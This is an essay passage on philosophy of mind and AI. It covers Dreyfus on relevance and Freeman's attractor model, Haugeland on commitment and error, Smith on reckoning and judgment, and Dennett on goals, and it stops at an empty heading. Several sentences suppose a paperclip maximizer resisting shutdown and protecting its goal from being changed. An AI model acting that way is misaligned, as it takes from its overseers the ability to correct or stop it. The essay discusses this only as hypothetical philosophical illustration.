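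After each sniff, the activity in the bulb settles into one of several stable patterns, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts. Freeman called each such pattern an *attractor* and the set of states that lead to it a *basin of attraction*. The rabbit develops a separate basin for each class of smells it learns. The pattern that appears depends on what such smells have meant to the rabbit in the past, and prepares the rabbit to eat, or perhaps to carry the carrot away. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift a little, whereas adding an item to a computer's memory normally leaves the other items unchanged.

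Dreyfus hoped that Freeman's model would explain how a brain that receives only physical energy can respond directly to what is significant, though he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the model was right. The rabbit would not need to represent the carrot, look up facts about carrots and infer what to do. Freeman also held that the whole arrangement of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, which might explain how an animal avoids getting stuck in one context. Freeman programmed the model on a computer, so by 2007 Dreyfus was not objecting to digital computers as such.

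In Freeman's model, the rabbit's needs affect how the connections change, since finding food strengthens them to the extent that it satisfies the rabbit. But the model doesn't require hunger to feel like anything. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, criticizes Dreyfus for giving too little attention to consciousness and so being too receptive to neural-network research, which Sharkey thinks reduces intelligence to electrical events. If Sharkey is right, Freeman may have explained how a rabbit picks out a carrot without explaining why the carrot matters to it. An explanation of how the rabbit picks out the carrot might still be all that an engineer needs to build an optimizer.

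### Wheeler's defence of representations

Dreyfus's 2007 paper is a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in which the philosopher Michael Wheeler argued that a cognitive science based on Heidegger was already emerging. Wheeler agreed with much of Dreyfus's criticism of older AI, but he wanted to keep a different kind of internal representation. An *action-oriented representation* contains little information, serves a specific action and depends on the context and the agent's point of view. Someone reaching for a cup might represent it only as within reach on the right, without its weight or its position in the room. Wheeler expected the brain to work without representations in extreme cases, and to use action-oriented representations together with other factors in the rest.

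Dreyfus replied that a system with many action-oriented representations must still determine which of them are relevant now. He took Wheeler's statement of the frame problem, replaced "beliefs" with "representations", and found that the problem applied equally to Wheeler's account. He also noted that Wheeler returned to the problem at the end of his book but offered no solution, instead asking readers to give some credence to his "informed intuitions".

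This is a fair complaint about the book, but one can similarly ask why a smell leads the brain of one of Freeman's rabbits into the carrot basin and not the fox basin. Dreyfus answers that past experience has shaped the basins. Wheeler could say that past experience also determines which representations become active. Dreyfus further claims that giving representations any role leads to a dead end, but he bases this on the failures up to 2007. Papert had objected to the same kind of inference in 1968, when Dreyfus concluded from the failures of a few early programs that no program could succeed.

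### Some concerns, bodily concerns or human concerns

Dreyfus ends the paper with a requirement he thinks nobody will ever meet. Even with a good model of the brain, a program would also have to model a body that closely resembles a human one. The model would have to include the needs and desires people have, what gives them pleasure or pain, how they move and the culture they grew up in. Only then would things matter to the program in such a way that it could learn to act intelligently in our world. This conclusion combines three claims:

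1. Picking out what is relevant requires concerns of some kind.
2. It requires bodily concerns, such as hunger and pain.
3. It requires human concerns.

Dreyfus himself gives the best reason to doubt that intelligence requires human concerns. In a note, he sets aside the special meaning found in human lives and says he will discuss the significance we share with animals. Freeman's rabbits pick out what is relevant to them without human purposes. The claim about human concerns can therefore apply only to acting intelligently in *our* world, where the machine has to recognize what is relevant to us.

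Even this weaker version is doubtful. *What Computers Can't Do* says that a Martian on earth who shared no human purposes would be as hopeless as a computer at telling what is relevant. But beekeepers learn what matters to bees without wanting any nectar themselves, and a Martian could study people in the same way and find out that they grieve for their mothers. The example shows that a learner needn't share the concerns of those it studies. It doesn't show that a learner could do without concerns altogether, since beekeepers want honey or simply like bees. A paperclip maximizer would also have a good reason to study people, because they own most of the wire it needs.

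In 1988, when artificial neural networks were becoming popular, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave another argument for the importance of human concerns. A neural network learns from examples and must then generalize to new cases. But *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* points out that any set of examples fits more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the differences are 2, 4 and 6. A network that answers 14 has still generalized, but differently from a designer who expected 16. Designers can prevent this by limiting which generalizations the network can make, but then it will lack the common sense to adapt to other contexts. The brothers conclude that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, a network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike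 body that could be injured.

Dreyfus's argument is about humanlike intelligence. A network with other needs might generalize in ways that suit those needs and seem strange to people. It would lack a human sense of what is reasonable, but it could still be very effective.

Whether intelligence requires bodily concerns is harder to judge. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because one can imagine intelligent systems that have none of them. Dreyfus replied that our bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give us our sense of the task at hand. This may be true of people, though the connection between hunger and an interest in prime numbers must be very indirect. But a fact about people does not settle what other intelligent systems could be like, which was Sutherland's point.

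Brey finds it unclear whether Dreyfus thinks intelligence needs a body to exist or only to develop. People who become paralysed can still reason abstractly, so at least some kinds of intelligence don't seem to need a working body. People more plausibly need bodies to develop intelligence, since children first use numbers for objects they can see and handle. But having a body can mean having limbs and senses, or having needs. A paralysed person still gets thirsty, while an industrial robot has an arm but no needs. Dreyfus's argument about relevance depends mainly on needs, while Brey's point about children is mainly about limbs and senses.

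The claim that relevance requires some concerns is by far the strongest of the three. A fact is relevant to something, and without any purposes, the weight of a chess piece would be no more or less relevant than its colour. But on this reading a purpose seems to be enough, and an optimizer has one. If its purpose is to make paperclips, wire is relevant to that purpose.

### Could a reward signal take the place of a concern?

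Dreyfus foresaw this reply. *What Computers Can't Do* considers giving the machine a prioritized list of objectives as its utility function, and rejects the idea. A list has to be specific, whereas a person's concerns become only as specific as the situation demands. The machine checks its list at set intervals to measure its progress, but a person's interest in a goal is always present and affects what she notices. People also often don't know what they need until they find it. For example, a man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before, but afterwards he feels he had needed her all along.

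The planner that chose between paperclips and stamps fits this description well. It applied its utility function after somebody else had decided which actions and outcomes to consider. But in another note to the 2007 paper, Dreyfus brings in a method that fits it less well. He thinks Freeman's model needs help from *temporal difference reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from changes in the reward it expects. The version he has in mind has two parts. A critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation, and an actor learns which movements to make. In the standard form of the method, the system calculates an error after every step:

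$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

$V(s)$ is the reward the critic predicted before the step, and $V(s')$ is what it predicts afterwards. $r$ is any reward received during the step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than expected, so the system becomes more likely to repeat the movement, while a negative error makes it less likely to do so.

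Suppose a rabbit running towards a carrot predicts a reward of 0.8, then finds the carrot stuck behind a root and lowers its prediction to 0.2. It has received no reward yet, so with $\gamma = 1$ the prediction error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Dreyfus suggests that when the expected reward drops like this, the brain switches to another attractor and the rabbit tries something else, such as dragging the carrot, without ever needing to represent its goal.

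This answers some of the objections from 1972. The predictions guide the system at every step, and nobody has to list in advance which features of the world affect them. The reward also doesn't have to be food. A machine rewarded for paperclips could learn to lower its prediction when the wire mill went on strike, and to look for another supplier.

Dreyfus could reply that he was adding the method to a model of an animal that already had needs. Food is good for the rabbit, and the reward reflects this, but a program's designer decides what produces its reward. Designers can also have a program learn the reward from people's judgments, which makes it less like a fixed list. The program is then learning what other people want, whereas the man in love was discovering a need of his own. This difference may well show that nothing matters to the program, but it doesn't show that the program will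 overlook relevant facts. The rabbit didn't choose what it finds rewarding either. If a reward signal can pick out what is relevant when nothing matters to the machine, then relevance requires a standard of better and worse, and caring is only one way to have such a standard.

A more practical difficulty is that a system most easily learns the relevance of things that have affected its reward before, and the jockey's mother dies only once. Taylor's bettor notices the death because she understands in general what it is to strain to win and how many things can interfere with that. A machine would have to reach a similar general understanding from other cases, and a reward signal alone does not guarantee that it will. Bodily needs don't guarantee it either, since a rabbit has them and would never connect the death with the race.

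## Existential commitment: Haugeland's account of being answerable for getting things right

A machine that picks out the relevant fact may still have the fact wrong. If the newspaper confused two jockeys, the bettor who reads that the jockey's mother has died forms a belief that is relevant but false. In his later work, Haugeland tried to explain how anyone can be wrong about something. He concluded that being wrong requires people who insist on getting things right, and that computers cannot do this.

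The meaning of "giving a damn" therefore changed. In 1979 it meant caring about who one is, which a reader needs to do to follow a story about shame. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), *Authentic Intentionality* (2002) and the 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, it mainly means caring whether one's results are true.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call being about something *intentionality*, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. As Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* (1987), a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything. The printed words "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have heard of him use them that way. Haugeland called this *derivative intentionality*, because the words get their meaning from something that already has it. *Original intentionality* doesn't come from anything else.

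The same encyclopedia entry describes an American drinks machine that goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc has the same effect, we say the machine has made a mistake. The owners then ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition as the American coin. There the machine accepts balboas, as its new owners want, and an American quarter counts as the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so its state is right or wrong only in relation to what the owners use it for.

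Daniel Dennett thought people were in the same position. He wrote that a shopping list somebody remembers has no more original meaning than one on paper. In 1987 he counted Haugeland as an ally on this point. But as Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss, Haugeland had introduced the distinction to ask whether only minds have original intentionality, and he came to think that some people do have it. He couldn't explain it just by saying the brain computes. *Authentic Intentionality* starts from the premise that cognition presupposes intentionality, so if cognition is computation, computation presupposes it too.

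His explanation, put briefly, is this:

1. A state is about something only if it can be wrong about that thing.
2. It can be wrong only if there are standards that results can violate.
3. Standards bind only if someone insists on them.
4. So original intentionality presupposes commitment.

The first step is hard to dispute. For example, a horoscope that would fit any day gets nothing right about a particular day. The other steps are more controversial, because biology or social custom might provide the standards without anyone's commitment.

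In his objection to biology, Haugeland imagines a species of bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. Suppose a healthy bird avoids a yellow butterfly that happens to be harmless. Haugeland thinks there are no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. The bird detects yellow and avoids it, as it evolved to do, and nothing about the bird makes its response mean "poisonous" rather than "yellow".

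Haugeland held that any account of objectivity must allow for everyone being wrong at once. The standards set by custom don't allow for this. If everyone in a town greets people by shaking hands, then shaking hands is the proper greeting there, and the whole town can't be wrong about it in the way it could be wrong about whether the earth moves.

### What it takes to play chess

Haugeland used chess to show how standards make error possible. The philosopher Henry Jackman sets out the account in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* before criticizing it. Chess has *regulations*, which govern what players may do, such as the rules that bishops move diagonally and players take turns. It also has *constitutive standards*, which include more than the rules. For example, pieces have to stay where the players put them. If the rooks drifted between moves, nobody could play, even though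 no player had broken a rule.

Players also need two sorts of skill, according to Haugeland. *Mundane skills* let them recognize and handle things in the game, for example by telling a bishop from a pawn or a diagonal from a straight line. *Constitutive skills* let them tell whether what they have recognized accords with the standards.

Suppose a chess player has one bishop left, which started on a dark square. She glances at the board and seems to see it on a light square. Nothing about the glance alone shows that it is mistaken. It conflicts with her earlier observations only when she applies the standard that a bishop never changes the colour of its square, and then something must be wrong. Her record of the game and her opponent's memory both put the bishop on dark squares, so they "gang up on" the glance, in Haugeland's phrase. She looks again and finds that the piece on the light square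 is a pawn.

She could have decided that bishops sometimes change colour. Then no observation would have been mistaken, and she would have had no reason to look again. So chess also requires *commitment*, meaning that players must refuse to accept a combination of results that the standards forbid. If people revise their standards at the first sign of trouble, Haugeland wrote, all testing is "a farce". He also thought every such practice needs an *excluded zone*, a range of results that people could recognize if they occurred but that the standards rule out, such as a dark-squared bishop becoming a light-squared one.

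The same is true outside games. Suppose an animal looks like a deer from a distance and like a cow from closer up. The first impression is an error only for someone who holds that deer don't turn into cows.

### The missing energy

In science, people have to discover whether their standards fit the world. A 1927 experiment illustrates this. Some radioactive nuclei decay by emitting an electron. Each nucleus of a given kind loses the same amount of energy, so if the electron carries it all away, every electron should have the same energy. Physicists instead measured a range of energies. Lise Meitner suspected that the electrons all started with the same energy and lost some of it before they were measured.

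Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by putting a radioactive source inside a calorimeter, which measures heat. Any energy the electrons lost inside the apparatus would still show up as heat. The fastest electrons carried about 1.05 million electronvolts, so if Meitner was right, each decay should have released that much heat on average. Ellis and Wooster measured about 0.35 million, so roughly two thirds of the expected energy was missing.

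The regulations here are the rules of good laboratory work, such as calibrating the instruments and reporting unwelcome readings. The most important standard is that energy is conserved. Preparing the source and reading the calorimeter take mundane skills, while seeing that the readings can't all be right if energy is conserved takes a constitutive skill. Physicists showed their commitment by not simply accepting the discrepancy. In the interview, Haugeland says that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. He thinks science is credible because scientists expose their claims to the risk of such conflicts, and that astrology lacks this credibility because astrologers don't take that risk.

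### Two kinds of responsibility

Haugeland distinguishes two ways of taking responsibility for such a conflict. *Ordinary responsibility* means caring that theory and observation agree, and working to find out what went wrong when they don't. Meitner's suggestion and the calorimeter both came from this kind of responsibility. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that most research consists of solving problems within a framework that nobody questions, and Haugeland adds that such research mostly succeeds.

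When it keeps failing, scientists need what Haugeland, following Heidegger, calls *authentic* responsibility, which means facing the possibility of having to give up the whole framework. Niels Bohr was prepared to do this, and suggested that energy might not be conserved in these decays. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an undetected particle was carrying off the missing energy. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956, so physicists did not have to give up conservation of energy.

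Newton's theory of gravity failed a similar test. Astronomers found a small drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory couldn't explain. Some searched for another planet that might be causing it, but there wasn't one. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

Kuhn called this sort of breakdown a *crisis*, and Haugeland links it to what Heidegger called *anxiety*. Heidegger distinguished anxiety from fear, which is always of something in particular, such as a bull in a field. In anxiety, none of a person's usual concerns matter to her any more, so they no longer guide what she does. A physicist in a crisis may find that years of training no longer help her decide which results to trust. On Haugeland's reading, she could lose her way of life as well as a theory.

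Existential commitment includes both kinds of responsibility, which can conflict because one favors keeping a theory and the other favors giving it up. A physicist who abandoned conservation of energy at the first conflicting measurement would have had no reason to look for the neutrino, while an astronomer who defended Newton whatever the evidence would have kept looking for a planet that does not exist. No rule determines when to stop defending a theory, and Bohr's proposal was wrong even though it was reasonable when he made it. Haugeland's examples concern theories and practices, and they leave open whether a person must also be ready to give up their final goals.

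### A dog, a chess program and a scientist who works for the salary

Haugeland attributed only *ersatz intentionality* to animals, meaning that they behave as if their states were about things, and we find it useful to describe them that way, but they don't hold themselves to any standard of getting things right. For example, a dog that hears a rustle may dig for a rabbit that isn't there, then give up and try somewhere else. The dog has excellent mundane skills, and rabbits matter to it, but as far as anyone can tell, it never judges that the rustle, the smell and the empty hole can't all be what they seem.

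So existential commitment requires much more than caring. If Haugeland is right about the dog, a being can care about many things and still have no thoughts of its own about them.

This conclusion is hard to accept, because it seems obvious that the dog expected a rabbit and was wrong. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, argues that Haugeland didn't have to accept it, because he overlooked a kind of error between malfunction and culpable mistake. Suppose a woman leaves her house, sees ten steps where there are twelve because of an optical illusion, and falls. Her eyes and brain are working normally and nobody would blame her, yet she misrepresented the stairs. Toribio calls this *mindless misrepresentation* and thinks the bird is capable of it. Its species uses yellow as a sign of poison, so a healthy bird that goes hungry rather than eat a harmless yellow butterfly has got something wrong.

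*Cognitive error* is more demanding. Toribio gives the example of Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Unlike the bird, Joe can be asked for his reasons, and he should have done better.

Toribio's middle category seems right. The birds avoid yellow butterflies because so many of them were poisonous. Haugeland could reply that the bird responds only to yellow and that "a sign of poison" is the biologist's description, but the reason for the avoidance is a fact about the birds' history, not about a biologist's interests. If Toribio is right, the second premise can still be true, because the bird's success at feeding safely provides a standard. The third premise is doubtful, because no bird insists on that standard. Haugeland would still have described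 something important that the bird lacks, but it would be accountability rather than intentionality.

A chess program raises a different difficulty. Dennett and Haugeland treat the program's goal of winning, and the aboutness of its internal states, as derivative. It never makes an illegal move, but only because programmers wrote it that way. They could also add a routine that checks every position against the record of the game and halts or rereads the board when the two conflict. The program would then have something very like a constitutive skill, and would catch the bishop on the light square more reliably than most people.

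Haugeland would say that the programmers are the ones who insist on the standard. But people get their standards from others too. Physics students learn from their teachers that energy is conserved, and if they can make that standard their own, then a standard's coming from outside doesn't prevent it from becoming one's own. Haugeland therefore has to explain what taking up a standard involves besides applying it reliably and acting on the result. His answer is that the student can also accept that the standard has failed and give it up, which a program with a fixed routine cannot do.

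A scientist might work only for her salary. She checks her results because careless people lose their jobs, and she would be just as careful in an insurance office. She cares about the truth only as a means to getting paid. Taken strictly, Haugeland's remark about people who don't give a damn would mean that she isn't a scientist, but it would be bizarre to deny that her measurements are about electrons.

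Haugeland can answer this objection, because in the interview he claims only that authentic responsibility is necessary "at least sometimes and in some people". Haugeland's editor likewise explains in *Dasein Disclosed* (2013) that, on the later view, at least some people must be able to take responsibility for keeping a shared understanding accountable to the things themselves. Committed colleagues can therefore keep physics accountable to the things it studies, and the salaried scientist can rely on the practice they maintain. But then she can think about electrons without having the commitment herself. A machine working in the same laboratory might rely on the practice in the same way, and Haugeland would need some other reason to treat it differently.

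Her salary also gives her a reason to be right only where someone might catch her being wrong, so she would lose nothing by inventing readings if she could do it safely. But a paperclip maximizer whose goal is actual paperclips, and not reports of them, would end up with fewer if it had a false belief about its stock of wire, even if nobody ever found out. It would have a reason to keep its theories in agreement with its observations, and to replace a theory that kept failing, though only for the sake of paperclips.

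### Can the standards themselves be wrong?

Jackman accepts that objectivity takes more than recognizing things, and that people also need general principles under which their findings can conflict. But he objects that Haugeland protects those principles too well. According to Haugeland, a conflict among findings can show that some of the findings are wrong, but not that a principle is. People may change a principle, but then they are changing "the game itself". Jackman calls this view quasi-conventionalist, comparing it with the conventionalism of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that the axioms of geometry define words like "line" and so can't be false of lines.

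This account works for chess, since people who let bishops move like rooks are playing a different game, but it works badly for cats. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots. Most of us would say we had been wrong about cats. Haugeland has to say there had never been any cats, since nothing met the standard of being an animal. Jackman adds that on this view Aristotle's followers would have been talking about objects in a world that never existed, rather than holding false beliefs about falling stones.

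Jackman is right about this. Astronomers were studying the same planet, Mercury, before and after Einstein replaced Newton's theory in 1915. Haugeland does say that constitutive skills are open to repair, and he compares this to adjusting a whole network of beliefs. But any belief in such a network, however general, may turn out false, whereas Haugeland allows only that a standard may prove unworkable.

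If the standards are deeply held beliefs that can be false, however, existential commitment seems less mysterious. People would need to hold some beliefs firmly enough to keep them after one bad measurement, but loosely enough to give them up when the evidence against them became overwhelming. A program can represent this by giving the conservation of energy a very high probability, lowering it a little with each failed explanation, and switching to a rival theory when the rival becomes more probable. Haugeland might answer that the program has nothing at stake in the change. Even if that is true, he would need to explain why having something at stake is necessary for being wrong.

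Another objection concerns the third premise, that standards bind only if someone insists on them. Crowell, in *Commitment*, quotes Haugeland as writing that existential commitment is "no sort of obligation" and that its authority comes only from itself. The philosopher Joseph Rouse found this paradoxical, because if only my own insistence binds me, I can release myself whenever I like. Borrowing a comparison from Kierkegaard, he likens such authority to that of a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate.

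Crowell replies on Heidegger's behalf that binding oneself is part of being a self, and that it starts from care rather than chosen rules. A simpler reply is that Ellis and Wooster could have stopped caring about the missing energy, but they couldn't have made the calorimeter show more heat by deciding that it did. Commitment explains why there is a test, and the world determines the result. This deals with the worry that the standards are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that whatever applies them must be a self, because an automated laboratory would have measured the same heat.

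### Refusing the highest-priority program

Haugeland told Pagondiotis that computers cannot be responsible because, unlike people, they cannot choose whether to follow the rules they are given. A computer can run many programs at once, and a secure operating system can stop a less important one. But the machine cannot refuse to execute the program with the highest priority, so long as the code is well formed.

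Haugeland rejected the reply that a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners is also following a rule, such as "do not murder", that outranks "obey orders". He called this idea "absurd, and even vile". He thought that someone who refuses out of love, faith or conscience is standing up and deciding who he is, and that the capacity to do this is the deepest essence of humanity.

He presumably disliked the reply because a soldier who said that a rule had made him refuse would sound like the comrades who said the same about their orders. We expect the soldier to answer for ranking the two rules as he did. But calling the reply vile doesn't refute it. A full explanation of his refusal might mention his upbringing, his temperament and the state of his brain, none of which he chose.

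Haugeland's comparison also confuses the processor with the whole system. In the same interview, he had replied to Searle that nobody ever supposed the processor would understand Chinese, and that the hope was for the whole system to understand it. Similarly, the question here is whether the whole system could reject what it had been told to do. That wouldn't require a processor that could refuse to execute its program, any more than a person's refusal requires a neuron that could refuse to fire.

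Language models often decline users' requests, but they can't refuse to run the program that does their arithmetic. That same program runs whether a model complies or declines, so we can't infer what the whole system can reject from the fact that its processor must execute its code.

Taking responsibility, as Haugeland meant it, requires the ability to question even one's highest priority, so a machine can refuse a request without taking responsibility. A paperclip maximizer might resist an order to shut down because obeying would mean fewer paperclips, and Haugeland could fairly describe that as carrying out its highest-priority program. He said he was "quite confident" that computational machines can't question their highest priority, but the point about priorities doesn't show that they must lack this ability.

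### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the most influential later version of this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he dedicated to Haugeland. Smith calls what computers do *reckoning*. They manipulate representations in ways that people can interpret as being about the world, without understanding what the representations are about. He calls the kind of thought he hoped people would live up to *judgment*, which the abstract of his 2019 talk "Reckoning and Judgment" defines as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation.

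A being with judgment *defers* to the world, meaning that when a representation and the world disagree, it takes the world to be right. Lucy Keer, in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), quotes Smith's example of a computer that somebody tells to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer has no way to treat the new stick as different from the original. It can deal with "whatever is in the slot" but not with the particular stick the person meant.

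The trickster would fool most people too. But a person who learned of the swap would realize that the file had gone to the wrong place, because she had one particular stick in mind. Smith thinks the purpose of representation is to keep a thinker accountable to things that are no longer affecting it.

An engineer could partly answer the complaint with a program that records the stick's serial number, tracks where it was last seen, and treats a swap as one possible explanation when something doesn't match. The trickster might forge the number, but the program could still represent the possibility that the stick in the slot was not the original, so it would distinguish in practice between an object and a description that fits it. Smith would not consider this enough. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), quotes him as requiring that a system also care about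 the difference between appearance and reality, and that the difference matter *to it*. He wrote that existing systems, in Haugeland's words, "don't give a damn."

The example supports the first requirement better than the second. It shows what goes wrong when a system has no representation of a particular object beyond its current input, but not what would go wrong if a system had such a representation, checked it against the world and corrected it, but nothing mattered to it.

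Smith nevertheless departs from Haugeland in two ways that matter for the optimizer. First, he treats reckoning and judgment as two kinds of intelligence, so he can accept that a machine without commitment is intelligent in one sense. He expected such reckoning systems to change the world. Second, he left open the possibility that machines could have judgment, which Haugeland had confidently rejected. Smith thought no existing approach to AI had begun to address judgment, but he expected people to live one day with "synthetic intelligent creatures", eventually designed by machines themselves.

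Smith also asked for more than Haugeland did. Haugeland's scientist has to be committed to getting physics right, but his account of error doesn't require her to be kind or fair. Smith wrote that judgment involves wisdom, prudence and even virtue, and that we find it lacking in people who ignore consequences or fail to uphold justice. By that definition, a paperclip maximizer lacks judgment however well it corrects its beliefs. But this follows because Smith included ethics in the definition, and whether a commitment to truth brings other values with it needs a separate argument.

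Keer found it hard to tell which parts of the book describe a mechanism and which sketch some future theory. David Chapman, who had built the game-playing program Pengi with Agre, replied under her review without having read the book. He guessed that its key observation was that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" would be, although original intentionality requires it. He thought this was right and important. It also means that nobody yet has a test for whether a machine meets this requirement.

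Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's for thirty years, thinks his verdict on AI still holds. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She grants that reckoning has produced gold medals in mathematics competitions and predictions of protein structure. Smith was terrified that people would use such systems for decisions that require judgment. That fear makes sense only if a system can be very capable without caring about what it does.

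## Whether having a goal is already a way of caring

A planner that counts only paperclips will turn down any number of stamps for one more paperclip. An onlooker might say that it cares about paperclips, and Smith would answer that it doesn't give a damn. Both could be right, because "cares" has several meanings. The second premise of the objection to the optimizer is that an optimizer cares about nothing, so the objection depends on which meaning is intended there.

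### Four meanings of "it cares"

"The system cares about X" may mean only that the system's behaviour is directed at X, so that it tries something else when one way of getting X fails (*directedness*). It may mean that success or failure in getting X leaves the system itself better or worse off (*stake*). It may also mean that the system feels X as mattering, the way a person feels pain (*feeling*), or that it approves of its own pursuit of X (*endorsement*).

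A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold, so it is goal-directed in a very simple way. It has no stake in the temperature, since a cold room doesn't harm it. If the boiler overheated and the house burned down, the thermostat would melt, but nothing in it responds to that danger.

A chess program is far more goal-directed, because it can find a way around almost any defence, but the program is the same afterwards whether it wins or loses.

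While an agent is learning a computer game from rewards, its results change the strengths of the connections in its network. After training, the developers usually keep those connections fixed, so losing no longer changes the network. Even during training, a change need not be a harm, because a low score alters the network in ways that tend to make it better at the game.

A bacterium finds sugar by swimming straight, then tumbling to face a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is increasing. This mechanism is hardly more sophisticated than the thermostat's, but a bacterium that fails to find food starves. A heroin addict pursues the drug resourcefully, suffers without it, and may or may not approve of pursuing it.

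| | Directedness | Stake | Feeling | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very simple | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reward-trained agent | Yes | Doubtful, and only in training | No good evidence | No |
| Bacterium | Simple | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Addict | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some cases |

The chess program is much better than the bacterium at achieving its goal, but only the bacterium has anything to lose if it fails. So skill at pursuing a goal is no evidence of having a stake in it.

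If caring means being directed at a goal, the second premise is false, since a paperclip optimizer is directed at making paperclips. Defenders of the premise must mean that caring requires something more, which the optimizer lacks. Daniel Dennett doubted that wanting something involves anything more than being directed at it.

### Dennett's case that pursuing a goal is enough

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) begins with how people predict behaviour. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, or more easily by assuming that it will work as its makers intended. Both methods are usually hopeless for a chess computer, so it is better to treat the machine as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, one might predict that it won't take a knight because it believes it would then lose a rook, and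 it wants to keep the rook. Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*. He claimed that a system really has beliefs if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and he treated desires in the same way.

This seems to count far too many things as having desires. Dennett himself imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The method correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that, so ascribing the desire adds nothing. With a chess computer, by contrast, the method is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

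Dennett argued that goals are real patterns in behaviour, whoever the observer is, and not just a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who can predict everything from the motions of particles. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone and tells her husband to bring home some wine because his boss is coming to dinner. A human who overhears her predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Unless the Martian also thinks in terms of what people want, it will miss that the husband would have arrived with the wine by many other routes.

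The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Something has a goal, on this test, only if the goal unites behaviors that no single mechanism explains. An animal, for example, looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A dog or a good planner passes, but a thermostat doesn't, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The sugar-seeking bacterium may fail for the same reason.

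Dennett also thought that the more connections a system has with the world, the more its states mean. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. If it could also recognize shivering people, shop around for fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be hard to use for anything but heating. A goal-indifferent optimizer is like the simple thermostat only in how easily its final goal can be replaced. If one switched it from paperclips to stamps, its knowledge of wire mills would still be about wire mills, and while it has the paperclip goal, that goal predicts a great deal of what it does.

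Dennett gives a good account of having an aim, but his method relies on a distinction between having an aim and having something at stake. He advises first attributing desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adding desires for whatever the system believes is good for it. This works for people and animals because things can be good or bad for them. With a chess program, one has to ask instead what its makers wanted it to do.

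In *Robot says*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalls John Marcher, the hero of Henry James's story *The Beast in the Jungle*. Marcher is helpful and considerate to his friend May Bartram for years, but finally discovers that she never really mattered to him. Someone who assumed he was devoted to her would usually have predicted his kindnesses correctly.

### What Marcher lacked

The American philosopher Bennett Helm would look to Marcher's emotions to find what he lacked. On Helm's account, caring about something means having a pattern of emotions focused on it. A woman who cares about her garden fears the frost, is relieved when it doesn't come, and gets angry when a neighbour's dog digs up the roses. Each of these emotions commits her to the others. If she said she had been afraid for the roses but felt no relief when they survived, we would doubt that she had been afraid. A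 machine can pursue a goal without any such pattern of emotions.

Dennett could accept most of this. Emotions affect behaviour, and a close enough observer might have noticed that Marcher was never anxious about May. An engineer could also reproduce the pattern in a gardening robot, with one internal state that diverts resources to threatened roses and another that releases them when the danger has passed. But Helm thinks of emotions as pleasures and pains, so he would want to know whether the robot feels anything, which he couldn't learn from its gardening.

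Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, was more interested in endorsement. He compared two addicts who crave the same drug equally. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad to have it and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt also described a *wanton*, who has desires but does not mind which of them leads to action. He thought that animals and very young children are wantons. In his later work, caring about something includes staying invested in it and wanting to keep wanting it.

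The chess program would be a wanton at best. A paperclip optimizer that protects its goal is a harder case. It would resist having its goal changed to stamps because it would then make fewer paperclips. In effect, it acts to keep wanting what it wants now. One could object that this resistance is only another means to the original goal. If an addict refused treatment only because he would buy less heroin once cured, we would see his refusal as a symptom of the addiction, not as approval of it.

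But a father might refuse a pill that would end his love for his daughter simply because she would be worse off, and nobody would conclude that he doesn't care about her. So a circular reason is not what disqualifies the optimizer from caring. Frankfurt's addicts suggest a better explanation. A person can side with a desire or against it, but an optimizer with a single final goal has no basis for opposing that goal, so it is hard to say what siding with it would add.

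### Bodies that can perish

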